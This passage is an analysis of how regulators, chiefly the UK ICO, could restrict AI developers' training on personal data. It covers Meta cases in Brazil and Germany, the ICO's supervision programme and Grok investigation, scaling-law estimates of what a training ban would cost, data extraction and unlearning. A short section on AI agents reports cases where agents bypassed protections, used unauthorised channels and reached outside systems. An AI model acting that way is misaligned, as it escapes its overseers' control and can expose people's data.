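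Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD gave it a little more time to prove compliance but kept the ban in place. In mid-July, Meta withdrew the generative AI features that Brazilian users already had, although the ANPD had not required this. Meta's delay of its chatbot in Europe also went further than the regulator had asked.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days, when Meta accepted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and open it to people without accounts. It also agreed not to train on the data of under-18s until the ANPD reached a decision about them. Meta could otherwise go ahead with training on the basis of legitimate interests, which the ANPD had questioned in July.

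### Germany's refusal to stop Meta

The last serious challenge to Meta's European training plans came in Cologne, where the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court for an injunction to stop the training before it began on 27 May 2025. Unlike the others, this challenge came from a consumer group and was decided by a court rather than a regulator.

The court refused on 23 May. After the summary examination that is usual in urgent cases, it considered the training lawful, and its reasoning followed the three parts of the legitimate interests test:

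- Developing an AI system was a legitimate interest.
- The court saw no equally effective method that was less intrusive, since Meta needed a very large amount of data and could not make all of it fully anonymous.
- The balance favoured Meta. The posts were already public, Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

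The second point is open to the same doubt as Meta's claim in Britain that it needed the posts, but the court asked only whether Meta could build the system it wanted in a less intrusive way.

The court's treatment of special category data was more surprising. If a man posts that his cousin has started chemotherapy, the exception for information that people have made public themselves does not apply, because the cousin did not post it. The court thought that the ban on using such data would protect the cousin only once she asked Meta to remove the information, an idea it took from an EU ruling about search engines. This interpretation makes large-scale training much easier to defend, but it gives little protection to people who don't know that someone has posted about them.

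The consumer group also argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram without consent, which the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking one person's data across the two services.

The parties could not appeal against the refusal, though a full trial could still reach a different result. A British court or tribunal would not have to follow the ruling, but a developer facing an enforcement notice would cite it.

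The Hamburg regulator, Thomas Fuchs, had told the court of his doubts about the training. He had also opened an urgent procedure under Article 66, which could have stopped Meta from using Germans' data for up to three months. He dropped the procedure on 27 May. The DPC had decided not to block the training, the Cologne court had found it lawful, and Fuchs did not think it made sense to act alone when Europe needed a common position.

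He had reason to doubt that acting alone would achieve much. In 2021 Hamburg used Article 66 to ban Facebook from processing data about German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, but the EDPB declined Hamburg's request to adopt final measures for the whole EU.

### Speed and force beside the British notice

An urgent British notice can bind a company after 24 hours, so the legal process is hardly slower in Britain. The larger difference is what a regulator must establish before acting.

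| Instrument | What it requires | When it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| British enforcement notice | ICO satisfied that the company has broken, or is breaking, the law | After 28 days, or after the appeal if there is one |
| British urgent notice | The same, plus reasons for urgency | After 24 hours |
| Italian provisional limitation | Apparent breach, with the investigation still open | On receipt |
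| Irish High Court application | Urgent need to protect people's rights | When the judge makes an order |
| Brazilian preventive measure | Risk of serious harm that is hard to repair | Immediately |
| Article 66 measure in the EU | Urgent need to protect people's rights | Immediately, for up to three months |

The Italian and Brazilian regulators could stop the processing first and finish investigating afterwards. The ICO has to be satisfied that there is a breach before it gives any notice, even an urgent one. Reaching that point could easily take months in a dispute over a huge training set. The ICO could instead base a short urgent halt on a simpler failure, such as a missing impact assessment.

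Regulators' habits matter as well, because the law alone doesn't explain why the Garante acted so much faster than the ICO. The Garante banned ChatGPT ten days after the fault that prompted its investigation. The ICO took 169 days from its first meeting with Snap about My AI to issue a draft order, which it never made final.

The ICO has one advantage over the Garante, because it no longer has to hand cases to a lead regulator in Dublin now that Britain has left the EU's system. OpenAI's successful argument in Rome would therefore not work in London. But leaving also means that the ICO bargains for only one country, whereas the DPC could offer Meta a settlement covering the whole EU.

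A British notice carries a much stronger threat than a Brazilian order, since the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover. EU regulators can fine a company the same share for defying an order. X had a further reason to settle its Irish case, because breaking an undertaking given to a court can be contempt. An ICO request carries no such threat unless the company expects a notice to follow.

### Real safeguards or a few lost weeks

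The Cross-Border Data Forum is disappointed by the formal record. After ChatGPT's launch, European regulators opened investigations in several countries and set up a joint task force, but they published only one final decision about that period, a fine that a court later annulled. That decision was also the clearest finding that a developer had trained a model without establishing a lawful basis, so its annulment leaves other developers with little formal precedent to fear.

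The delays give some support to the view that these measures have little effect. OpenAI lost 29 days in one country and Meta lost 59 in Brazil, although Meta waited almost a year in the EU and DeepSeek's ban has lasted longer. None of the companies is known to have delayed a new model because of these measures. They were free to continue with data from elsewhere. Only X faced action against large-scale training already under way, and its next Grok model appeared within a week.

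The argument that regulators won real safeguards depends on changes to products. OpenAI gave non-users a way to object, Meta removed identifying details, and Brazil kept children's posts out of training while it considered the matter. The Cross-Border Data Forum believes that OpenAI would not have made any of its changes voluntarily, including setting up in Europe. But OpenAI told the Rome court that it created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, which weakens the claim about Europe. The privacy tools are better evidence, because OpenAI introduced them within weeks of an order that demanded them.

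Most of these safeguards require people to learn about the training, find the form and object before the company uses their data. Their value depends on how many people manage that, and Meta does not appear to have published how many Europeans did. The commitments on private messages are more valuable in this respect because they protect people without requiring them to do anything.

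## The regulator's supervision of AI developers and its Grok investigation, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 the ICO dealt with Meta and LinkedIn separately over their use of members' posts. In 2025 it set up a standing programme to supervise the developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. By October 2026 ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, but none is known to have stopped training as a result.

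### Eleven developers under supervision

The ICO chose 11 companies to supervise. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator considered each company's risk of breaking the rules, share of the British market and use of higher-risk training data. Ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh was xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation.

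DeepSeek is the most surprising name on the list, because it refused to accept the Italian regulator's authority. Such a company may find an informal approach easier to accept, since it can cooperate without conceding that a regulator has authority over it.

The ICO announced the results on 8 October 2026. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists changes including clearer explanations of how the companies use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Some changes had been promised but not yet made, and the ICO said it was monitoring progress. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its different purposes for processing personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple promised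 to add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, the written record of how it applied the three-part test.

Anthropic's policy for non-users gives some idea of how useful these changes are. The company updated the document in autumn 2025 and changed its name from a notice on model training, according to its own list of policy changes. The *Model training notice* explained that Anthropic's web crawler does not enter password-protected pages and obeys the standard signal for refusing crawlers. It also listed other sources, including purchased datasets and conversations from users who had agreed to their use. A journalist or a regulator can check statements like these against what the company does, but the woman whose chemotherapy featured in her local newspaper has no reason to read the privacy policy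 of a company she has never dealt with.

The ICO also published what it expects of all foundation model developers. They must identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, be meaningfully transparent about it, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Most of this restates existing law, but the last requirement could be more demanding in practice because a developer would need evidence that a safeguard such as a filter works, not just a description of it.

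None of the reported commitments involves halting training or removing data from an existing model. The programme was not designed to be very confrontational. *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*, a Mondaq commentary on the June 2025 plan that made foundation models a priority, notes that the ICO had scheduled formal audits only for police forces. In October 2026 the ICO said it would keep working with developers that engage constructively, and would intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards.

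### What the ICO asked of web scrapers in 2024

The ICO had settled much of its approach to scraping in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, published in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests could be a lawful basis for training on scraped personal data, and considered it the only one available under current practice. It also described this scraping as high-risk and "invisible", so a developer that told the public too little would struggle with the balancing part of the legitimate interests test.

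The ICO became stricter about the necessity of scraping. When its consultation began in January 2024, it had seen little evidence that anyone could build generative AI from smaller, proprietary datasets. Respondents then pointed out that developers could get data in other ways, such as from a publisher that collects personal data directly from people and licenses it openly. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) explains that the ICO therefore left it to developers to show that they needed to scrape.

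The law firm Cooley questioned whether the small market in licensed personal data could supply enough for the latest models, and could not see what evidence the ICO had relied on. The objection seems right about volume, but the necessity test concerns the personal data, and a developer may need an enormous amount of text without needing the names and medical histories in it. Showing a need for web data is therefore only part of showing necessity.

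In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), the ICO wrote that developers had "no excuse" for failing to build data protection into their products from the start. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, Stephen Almond, who had handled the Meta case, warned that the ICO would turn its attention to "organisations that are not doing enough".

### Special category data and the missing condition

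By October 2026 the ICO was more sympathetic. It acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with British data protection law and with the principle of data protection by design. In 2024 it had allowed no excuses on that principle. It also said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government, because a solution would need ministers and industry as well as regulators. The ICO did not call the training unlawful, but it is unusual for a regulator to announce that an industry's leading companies have trouble complying with existing law.

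Special category data is the clearest case. Jameson points out that none of the extra legal conditions for processing it applies neatly or generally to building a model. The plausible candidates are these:

- Explicit consent, and the condition for information that people have manifestly made public, seldom help with what others have written about a person.
- A controller can rely on substantial public interest, but British law limits this to a list of specific situations, such as preventing fraud and monitoring equality at work. Training a general-purpose model isn't on it.
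- The research condition requires the research to be in the public interest, which a company training a commercial chatbot would have to prove.

Developers can filter the data, but no filter fully solves the problem. If a developer removes every page that mentions cancer, its model will contain very little medical information. If it tries to remove only the pages that link a named person to an illness, it needs software to find them among billions of documents, and that software will miss some. Political opinions are special category data too, so the problem extends to ordinary reports of who spoke at a party conference.

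The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, offer a partial way out. The regulators accept that a developer cannot always know before scraping whether it will pick up special category data, even with filters. They rely on *GC and Others*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines, which cannot check every page before they index it. As Jameson explains, the EDPB thinks incidental and residual collection may fall outside the strict ban, case by case, if it meets four conditions:

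- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not collect the data intentionally.
- It was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the data would be there.
- The developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

A developer that scrapes a local newspaper and happens to pick up the report on the cancer patient has a reasonable case on the second and third conditions. One that scrapes a support forum for people with HIV does not, because anyone could have predicted what the forum contained. The fourth condition would require something like an output filter that stops the chatbot from repeating a stranger's diagnosis. The comparison with a search engine is the weakest part. A search engine links to the newspaper's page, and its operator can remove the link if the patient complains, but a chatbot writes its own answer, so its developer has no link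 to remove.

The ICO raised the same objection in 2024. Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* lists, among the beliefs the ICO called misconceptions, the idea that case law on search engines applies to generative AI. The ICO also insisted that the law covers incidental as well as intentional processing. This makes the EDPB's exception risky to rely on in Britain. A developer could still argue for it before a tribunal, because the search engine ruling dates from 2019, when Britain was in the EU, and British tribunals generally still follow rulings from that time.

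The two approaches are closer on other points, though the EDPB's draft is more specific about what a scraper should do. To keep the data accurate, for example, the EDPB recommends scraping from reliable sources, recording when each item was collected and validating the data before training on it. The draft also covers developers that hire another company to scrape for them.

### What the gap means for a stop order

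The ICO can issue an enforcement notice to an organisation that processes special category data without meeting a condition for doing so. If no condition fits web-scale training, the ICO may have grounds for an order against almost every developer of a general-purpose model, including the ten it has just praised for cooperating.

The ICO would struggle to use that ground, though. A developer could tell the tribunal that its rivals train in the same way, that the ICO has known about the problem since at least 2024, and that the ICO itself described it as a technical challenge for government to help solve. None of this would make the training lawful, and the ICO warned developers in 2024 that following common practice does not guarantee they are meeting people's expectations. But it would matter greatly in deciding whether a ban was proportionate, the issue on which the ICO lost against Experian.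 The ICO would have a stronger case against a developer that had been careless by the industry's own standards, such as one that scraped patient forums without a filter.

Ministers could fill the gap without a new Act of Parliament. Section 10 of the Data Protection Act lets them add conditions for processing special category data through regulations, which Parliament must approve. For example, they could permit incidental collection for AI training if developers use filters and answer complaints. This would remove the ICO's broadest ground for an order but give the regulator a clearer rule to enforce against developers that ignored the safeguards.

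The government has shown more interest in helping AI companies than in restraining them. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the regulator for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", which the ICO (2026) delivered on 29 May. Bishop and colleagues note that the new Burnham administration then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had overseen AI policy, less than a week after the announcement of the ICO's seven new board members. The ICO is therefore raising its problem with a government that has only recently reorganised responsibility for AI policy.

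### What the 2025 Act changed for developers

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not close the gap. Its main data protection provisions, including looser rules on automated decisions, took effect on 5 February 2026 (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*). Two other changes help developers less than their names suggest.

The Act defines scientific research to include anything that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. This can include technological development. Researchers have more freedom to reuse data collected for another purpose, sometimes without telling each person. An AI company could plausibly claim this treatment when testing a new training method. The claim is weaker for the training run that produces its next commercial chatbot, although the same engineers may do both. The change is modest, since the law's introductory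 text already counted privately funded work as research. A company doing research still needs a lawful basis, and the public interest requirement for special category data remains.

The Act also created "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes for which a controller can skip the balancing test. The list covers national security, public safety, emergencies, crime, safeguarding vulnerable people and certain requests from public bodies. It doesn't include AI training, so the balancing test still applies to developers. Ministers can add purposes by regulations if they consider the processing necessary to protect an important public objective. They could try to add AI training, but this would provide only a lawful basis, and a developer would still need the extra condition for special category data.

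### Whether a trained model contains personal data

An order against training stops a company from processing data it has collected. The ICO's power to also stop the company from keeping or running the finished model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. If it does, even storing the model counts as processing.

The Hamburg regulator argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A language model splits text into short fragments and learns numbers that describe how the fragments relate to one another. In Hamburg's view, neither the fragments nor the numbers contain information about a particular person, even if the model can sometimes reproduce a sentence from its training data. A person could therefore demand correction of what a chatbot says about her, but not deletion of anything from the model. Unlawful training would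 not by itself make using the model unlawful.

This doesn't conflict with Hamburg's later doubts about Meta, since training on people's posts counts as processing personal data, whatever ends up in the model. It would, though, severely limit a regulator that acted only after training had finished. The regulator could still punish the company and restrict what the chatbot did with people's data, but it could not make the company delete the weights on the ground that they contained personal data.

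In December 2024, the EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. It declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it through ordinary questions. A regulator must consider all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, and the developer needs documents to support its claim. A model that passes when only a few engineers have access to it could fail if anyone can download its weights.

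The EDPB also accepted that a regulator might order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, if that was proportionate. But if the developer had made the model truly anonymous, the law would no longer apply to the model's use, even if the original training was unlawful. This gave developers a reason to remove personal data from their models after training, and a possible way to avoid the consequences of having used it.

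The ICO's position is closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. In 2024 it listed as a misconception the claim that AI models do not store personal data, replying that they can contain it. Its October 2026 report pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models. According to Poireault, the ICO noted that this data may include email signatures and passwords. The ICO also accepts that nobody has solved the problem of removing a person's details from a trained model (Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*), which suggests that it thinks models can contain such details.

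It seems more accurate to say that a model can contain personal data than to say that all models do or that none do. A large model can probably reproduce a politician's date of birth that appears on thousands of pages, but probably not the details of a man who once wrote to a newspaper. The Hamburg data protection authority is right that a model has no table row with someone's name in it. But if a stranger can get a private person's phone number by asking the model, it makes little difference to that person whether the number was stored as text or as a pattern of weights.

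Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) notes that both regulators mentioned "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch, but only the ICO acknowledged that it had not yet proved feasible in practice. If the technique doesn't work well enough, an order to erase one person's data from a model could amount to an order to retrain or withdraw the model, and the ICO would have to justify it on that basis.

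Companies that build on someone else's model may also face liability if it was trained unlawfully. A British bank, for example, might use an American developer's model without knowing how it was trained. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the EDPB considered whether liability could spread to such a user and that the ICO's 2024 response did not. Under the EDPB's approach, if the model still contains personal data, the bank should make reasonable checks on how the developer obtained its data. A finding against one developer could therefore affect thousands of its customers, which could make a regulator hesitate to issue one.

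### The Grok investigation

On 3 February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that operates X in Europe, and X.AI LLC, the American company that develops Grok. The investigations cover how the companies processed personal data in connection with Grok, and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. Users had reportedly been making such images of real people without their consent. The Irish regulator opened its own inquiry two weeks later.

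The investigation focuses much more on Grok's output than on its training. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and so is a fake sexual image of her, because it relates to her even though it is false. The ICO can examine what the companies did with the photograph, whether they had a lawful basis and what precautions they took before launch, without deciding whether Grok's weights contain her data.

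An order would also be easier to draft and defend than a ban on training, because the ICO could forbid the companies from using photographs of real people in Britain to generate sexualised images without restricting the rest of Grok. The harm can be severe and falls on particular people, possibly including children, so it fits the ICO's test for an urgent notice far better than training on old forum posts does. Yet the ICO is not publicly known to have issued one. X had announced restrictions on the feature in January, which may have weakened the argument for urgency.

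Stan reported on 8 October that the investigation was still under way, and the ICO does not appear to have published a result since. Ten months is not long by the standards of the Experian or Clearview cases. However, the ICO paused its supervision of xAI because of the investigation, so xAI is the only one of the 11 developers missing from the October list of commitments, even though it gave the ICO the most obvious cause for concern. The investigation may cover some of the same issues as the paused supervision, but its announced subject is sexualised content, not xAI's training data in general.

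### Enquiries about AI agents

The ICO has since shifted its attention towards AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human supervision. By October 2026 it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used communication channels without authorisation and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

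These enquiries are not formal investigations, and the ICO has not announced any breach. Its authority also depends on personal data being involved. The ICO has an obvious interest if an agent breaks into a server and reads customer accounts. Data protection law would have little relevance if the server contained only mathematical problems, though the failure of control might be just as alarming.

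Responsibility could also be disputed. Heaton, a technology consultant, tells businesses that they, rather than the company that built the tool, are mostly responsible for what their agents do with personal data. That advice is sensible for a firm that sets up an agent to update its customer records, but less helpful when a developer is testing an agent in its own laboratory. The developer chose the task and ran the software, so it would find it hard to blame anyone else if the agent obtained strangers' data.

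On the day it announced the enquiries, the ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Its six themes included the security of agents, the records organisations keep of agents' actions, and who counts as the controller (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO will use the answers to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code to become the benchmark for good practice, which would make it easier for the ICO to show that a developer had fallen short. In its 13 November report on online advertising, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

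## What an order could do to a frontier training run

Suppose the ICO orders a leading AI lab to stop training on the personal data of people in the UK. The lab is a month into pre-training its next model, on thousands of chips that run day and night. A narrow order would cover only British users' posts and chats, while a wide one would cover all scraped text that may contain personal data about people in the UK.

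The narrow ban would probably delay the lab by a few days. The wide ban could in theory end the run, but the ICO would find it much harder to defend.

### Which labs the ICO could bind

The easier target is a lab that has staff and makes decisions in London. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, although Google also has AI researchers and data centres in other countries. If the people who choose the training sources work in London, the British company that employs them may well be a controller. If the parent company in California makes the final decisions, British law can still apply because of the London office's part in the work, wherever the training takes place. The ICO would have to address its notice to the right company, and Google does not appear to have said publicly which of its companies decides what data its Gemini models are trained on. But the ICO could inspect the office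 and interview the engineers to find out.

The ICO has less power over a lab that trains abroad and whose only business in Britain is selling to users. British law covers those users' chats but may not cover scraped text about anyone else. However, *Clearview AI's UK ruling*, a guest post on Legal IT Insider, describes the ruling as a signal that the law can apply to an overseas company that uses UK residents' data for its own commercial purposes, even if it has no British customers. But that ruling also depended on Clearview's connection to monitoring.

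The narrow ban could therefore bind either kind of lab, but the wide ban would be legally secure only against the one in London. Labs that only sell in Britain are rarer than they might seem. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, which might be enough to put them in the same position as the London lab under the ICO's reasoning in Snap's case.

### What the lab could do in reply

The lab has several possible replies, and it could combine them:

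- It could exclude British accounts, as Meta and LinkedIn did during their pauses. This would deal with most of the narrow ban.
- It could filter the text with software that finds names, addresses and similar details, then masks them or drops the page. This would help with the wide ban but would miss some people.
- It could use other data instead, such as licensed text, synthetic text or code.
- It could appeal, which would suspend an ordinary notice but not an urgent one.
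- It could withdraw its product from Britain. This would end the supply of new British chats and, for a foreign lab, remove the best legal ground for an order against its later training. It would do much less for a lab whose engineers work in London, and it wouldn't undo a breach that had already happened.

Under an urgent version of the narrow ban, the lab would pause the run, save the model's weights, remove the British accounts from the data it had not yet used, and resume from the saved weights. This might take days if the lab had kept the account details with the text, since sorting by account would then be fairly simple. It would take longer if the lab had removed those details to protect its users' privacy.

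Text that the model has already been trained on is a harder problem. Developers normally shuffle their pre-training data, which would scatter the British posts through the whole run. Every version of the weights saved after the first few hours would then have been trained on some of those posts. If the ICO also ordered the lab to discard those weights, the lab would lose a month of work. Chats are easier because developers often use them for fine-tuning, after pre-training has finished. The lab could go back to the weights it saved before that stage and repeat only the fine-tuning.

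### How much the missing data would matter

A formula from 2022 gives a rough idea of what the lab would lose. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. From several hundred training runs, the researchers estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

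Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084, or about 1.82. Removing data changes only the last term:

- With all the data: 410.7 ÷ (15 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.0840
- After losing 2%: 410.7 ÷ (14.7 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.0845
- After losing half: 410.7 ÷ (7.5 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.1020

So removing 2% of the data raises the loss by about 0.0005 (0.03%), and removing half raises it by about 0.018 (1%).

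The 2% figure for the narrow ban is an assumption, because developers don't publish how much of their training text comes from British users. It is probably too high for most labs, since Britain has less than 1% of the world's population and users' posts and chats are only part of a training set. It could be too low for a company that trains mainly on its own English-language social network.

These losses are easier to judge as delays. A lab with less data could train a larger model to reach the loss it had planned. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the same formula gives the extra computation needed. The table assumes that the original run takes 69 days, the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

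| Data lost | Tokens left | Rise in loss | Computation to make up for it | Extra time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.7 trillion | 0.0005 | 1% more | 17 hours |
| 8% | 13.8 trillion | 0.002 | 5% more | 3 days |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 0.018 | 2.2 times as much | 80 days |
| 75% | 3.75 trillion | 0.040 | 94 times as much | More than 17 years |
| 90% | 1.5 trillion | 0.076 | No model would be large enough | Not possible |

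To make up for losing half the data, for example, the lab would have to bring A/N^a down from 0.046 to 0.028. That takes a model 4.3 times as large, which would also cost more to run. The required size rises so steeply because even an infinitely large model can only remove the 0.046. Once the lab has lost about 79% of its data, the shortage adds more than 0.046 to the loss, and no increase in model size can fully make up for it.

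This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the constants are old. The researchers fitted them to runs of up to about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount here, and developers have since changed both their data and their methods. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses the same form of equation, after picking out the best training settings for each combination of model size and data. But researchers have to estimate the constants again for each set of experiments, so a lab in 2026 would get different numbers.

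The formula also treats every token as equally useful. British posts contain slang and local references that American posts do not, so a model trained without them would get worse at British text by more than the average suggests. Meta made roughly this argument for using British posts. The lab could, however, train on the remaining text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same data were almost as good as fresh data, and that the benefit faded with further repetition. A lab that lost three-quarters of its text might therefore undo most of the damage in the table by training on the rest four times, unless it was already repeating its best material.

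### Evidence from filtered and synthetic data

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing websites that ask AI companies not to copy their pages from training data. The researchers took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, and removed every site that had refused at least one of a list of crawlers by January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each version.

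The model trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, against 42.5 for the model trained on everything. Its lead came from one test, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the other nine, it averaged about 0.3 points lower, which is also a tiny difference.

The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4% of the tokens. The average was still 42.6, and the model did no worse on questions about recent or real-world facts. Other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 tokens with the *New York Times*. After the filtering, which removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did.

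Removing one source from the training data has very little effect on the model, which makes an order easier for a lab to comply with but less effective at protecting people. For example, if the lab drops the local newspaper that reported on a woman's chemotherapy, the model may still learn about her illness from a site that copied the story.

Some kinds of text were harder to replace. The filtered model was worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to mislead it. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on permitted text and continued its training with and without some of the blocked pages. The blocked medical pages made a noticeable difference. A lab that removed health information to avoid special category data could expect a similar problem.

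These were small models, and a website's refusal is only a rough stand-in for a ban on personal data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, shows that developers of larger models can at least apply websites' current refusals to pages that crawlers collected earlier. English lost more text than the other languages did, so an exclusion can affect languages unevenly.

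Synthetic text could replace some of what a lab removed, though it works best as a supplement. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared training on ordinary web pages, web pages rephrased by a model, and textbook-style text written by a model. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. With large amounts of data, a mixture of about one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss several times faster than ordinary text alone. Textbook-style text on its own did notably worse in many subjects.

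A lab under the narrow ban could easily make such a mixture, because it would still have nearly all its web pages. Under the wide ban, the first step, rephrasing the pages, would be a problem. Running a page about a man in Leeds through a model is processing, and the new version is likely to contain the same facts about him.

A model trained only on code and mathematics would be a poor general-purpose chatbot. Licensed text would be a closer substitute for the data the lab had lost, though Cooley doubts there is enough of it. This hardly matters under the narrow ban, because a lab that is short of British chats can use American ones.

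### The case for discarding the web corpus

A filter for the wide ban would have to recognise which people live in the UK, and most web pages give no reliable sign of this. Selecting web addresses that end in ".uk" helps a little, but it misses a nurse in Cardiff who writes on an American diabetes forum and catches a London newspaper's article about a senator from Ohio. Software can find the name Sarah Jones, but it can't identify which of the thousands of women with that name the page is about. It may miss someone whom the page identifies only by her job and village.

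According to Jameson, European regulators accept that filters cannot always rule out sensitive information in advance. Where someone lives seems at least as hard for a filter to detect as an illness.

The order's wording makes this worse because it covers text that "may" contain data about people in the UK, so the lab would have to leave out every page it could not clear. It could not safely clear a page just because it found no British name there. Running the filter is also processing, which a ban on all processing would forbid unless the ICO made an exception. Read literally, such an order would leave the lab with no lawful way to sort the pages, and it would have to discard the web corpus.

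The loss would then be near the bottom of the table. The lab would still have mathematics, code without authors' names, and documents that plainly concern no living person. Even repeated four times, this data might not replace trillions of tokens of web text, and it would teach the model very little about current public life. This is the best argument that a privacy order could stop a frontier run completely.

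It depends on the ICO choosing the widest possible wording and keeping it through a challenge. The ICO's commitment to the least onerous effective measure and the Experian ruling would both count against that. The lab would argue that discarding the corpus to protect people in the UK means discarding billions of pages about people in other countries or about nobody. It could offer instead to mask names and contact details, remove websites with a lot of health information and add output filters.

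According to Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO expects privacy technology to keep improving and thinks this could protect people better while keeping AI systems useful. That view would also help the lab, because a regulator that expects better filters would find it awkward to argue that discarding everything is the only adequate remedy.

A more defensible order might name certain websites, certain kinds of information and a standard the filter must meet. If the lab lost 8% of its tokens as a result, the formula gives about three days of extra training. Building and testing the filter would probably take longer.

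### Extracting personal data from a finished model

If the lab finishes the run before a ban binds it, the dispute will be about the weights. The ICO would have a stronger case if it could show that the weights contain personal data. The most direct evidence would be output in which the model reproduces some of that data.

Extraction still works on commercial models with safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and measured how much of a book could be recovered in long, near-verbatim blocks. The amount recovered varied by model, as did the settings used. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the experiment makes it hard to claim that a commercial model keeps no copies of its training text.

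Books may be easier to extract than other text, though, because a famous novel may appear in a web corpus hundreds of times, in full and in quotations. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a page on one woman's illness could be extracted if it appears only once or twice.

Researchers can also mistake copying from the prompt for memory. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat any text in its prompt, even text that was never in its training data. A test that uses only training data could count this copying as successful extraction. The paper's remedy is to compare known or suspected training text with similar text the model cannot have seen.

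For example, the ICO could collect 1,000 email signatures from the training data and 1,000 similar ones written after training ended. It could give the model the first half of each and count how often the model supplied the right phone number. If the model got 40 of the old signatures right and none of the new ones, it would almost certainly have memorised some of the old ones. If it did equally well on both, it would probably be guessing from a pattern, such as a company's shared switchboard number. To run this test, the ICO would first have to demand the training data from the lab.

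### Unlearning and orders to delete

If the ICO found personal data in the weights, the lab would probably offer to remove it through unlearning. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. This takes a small fraction of the computation needed for a new training run.

Unlearning often hides information without erasing it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, describes several ways the removed text has been recovered. Carefully chosen prompts can draw it out, and larger models seem more vulnerable to this. A small amount of further training on related but harmless material can also restore it. So a developer could remove a man's address, fine-tune the model for customer service in his town, and find that the model could produce the address again.

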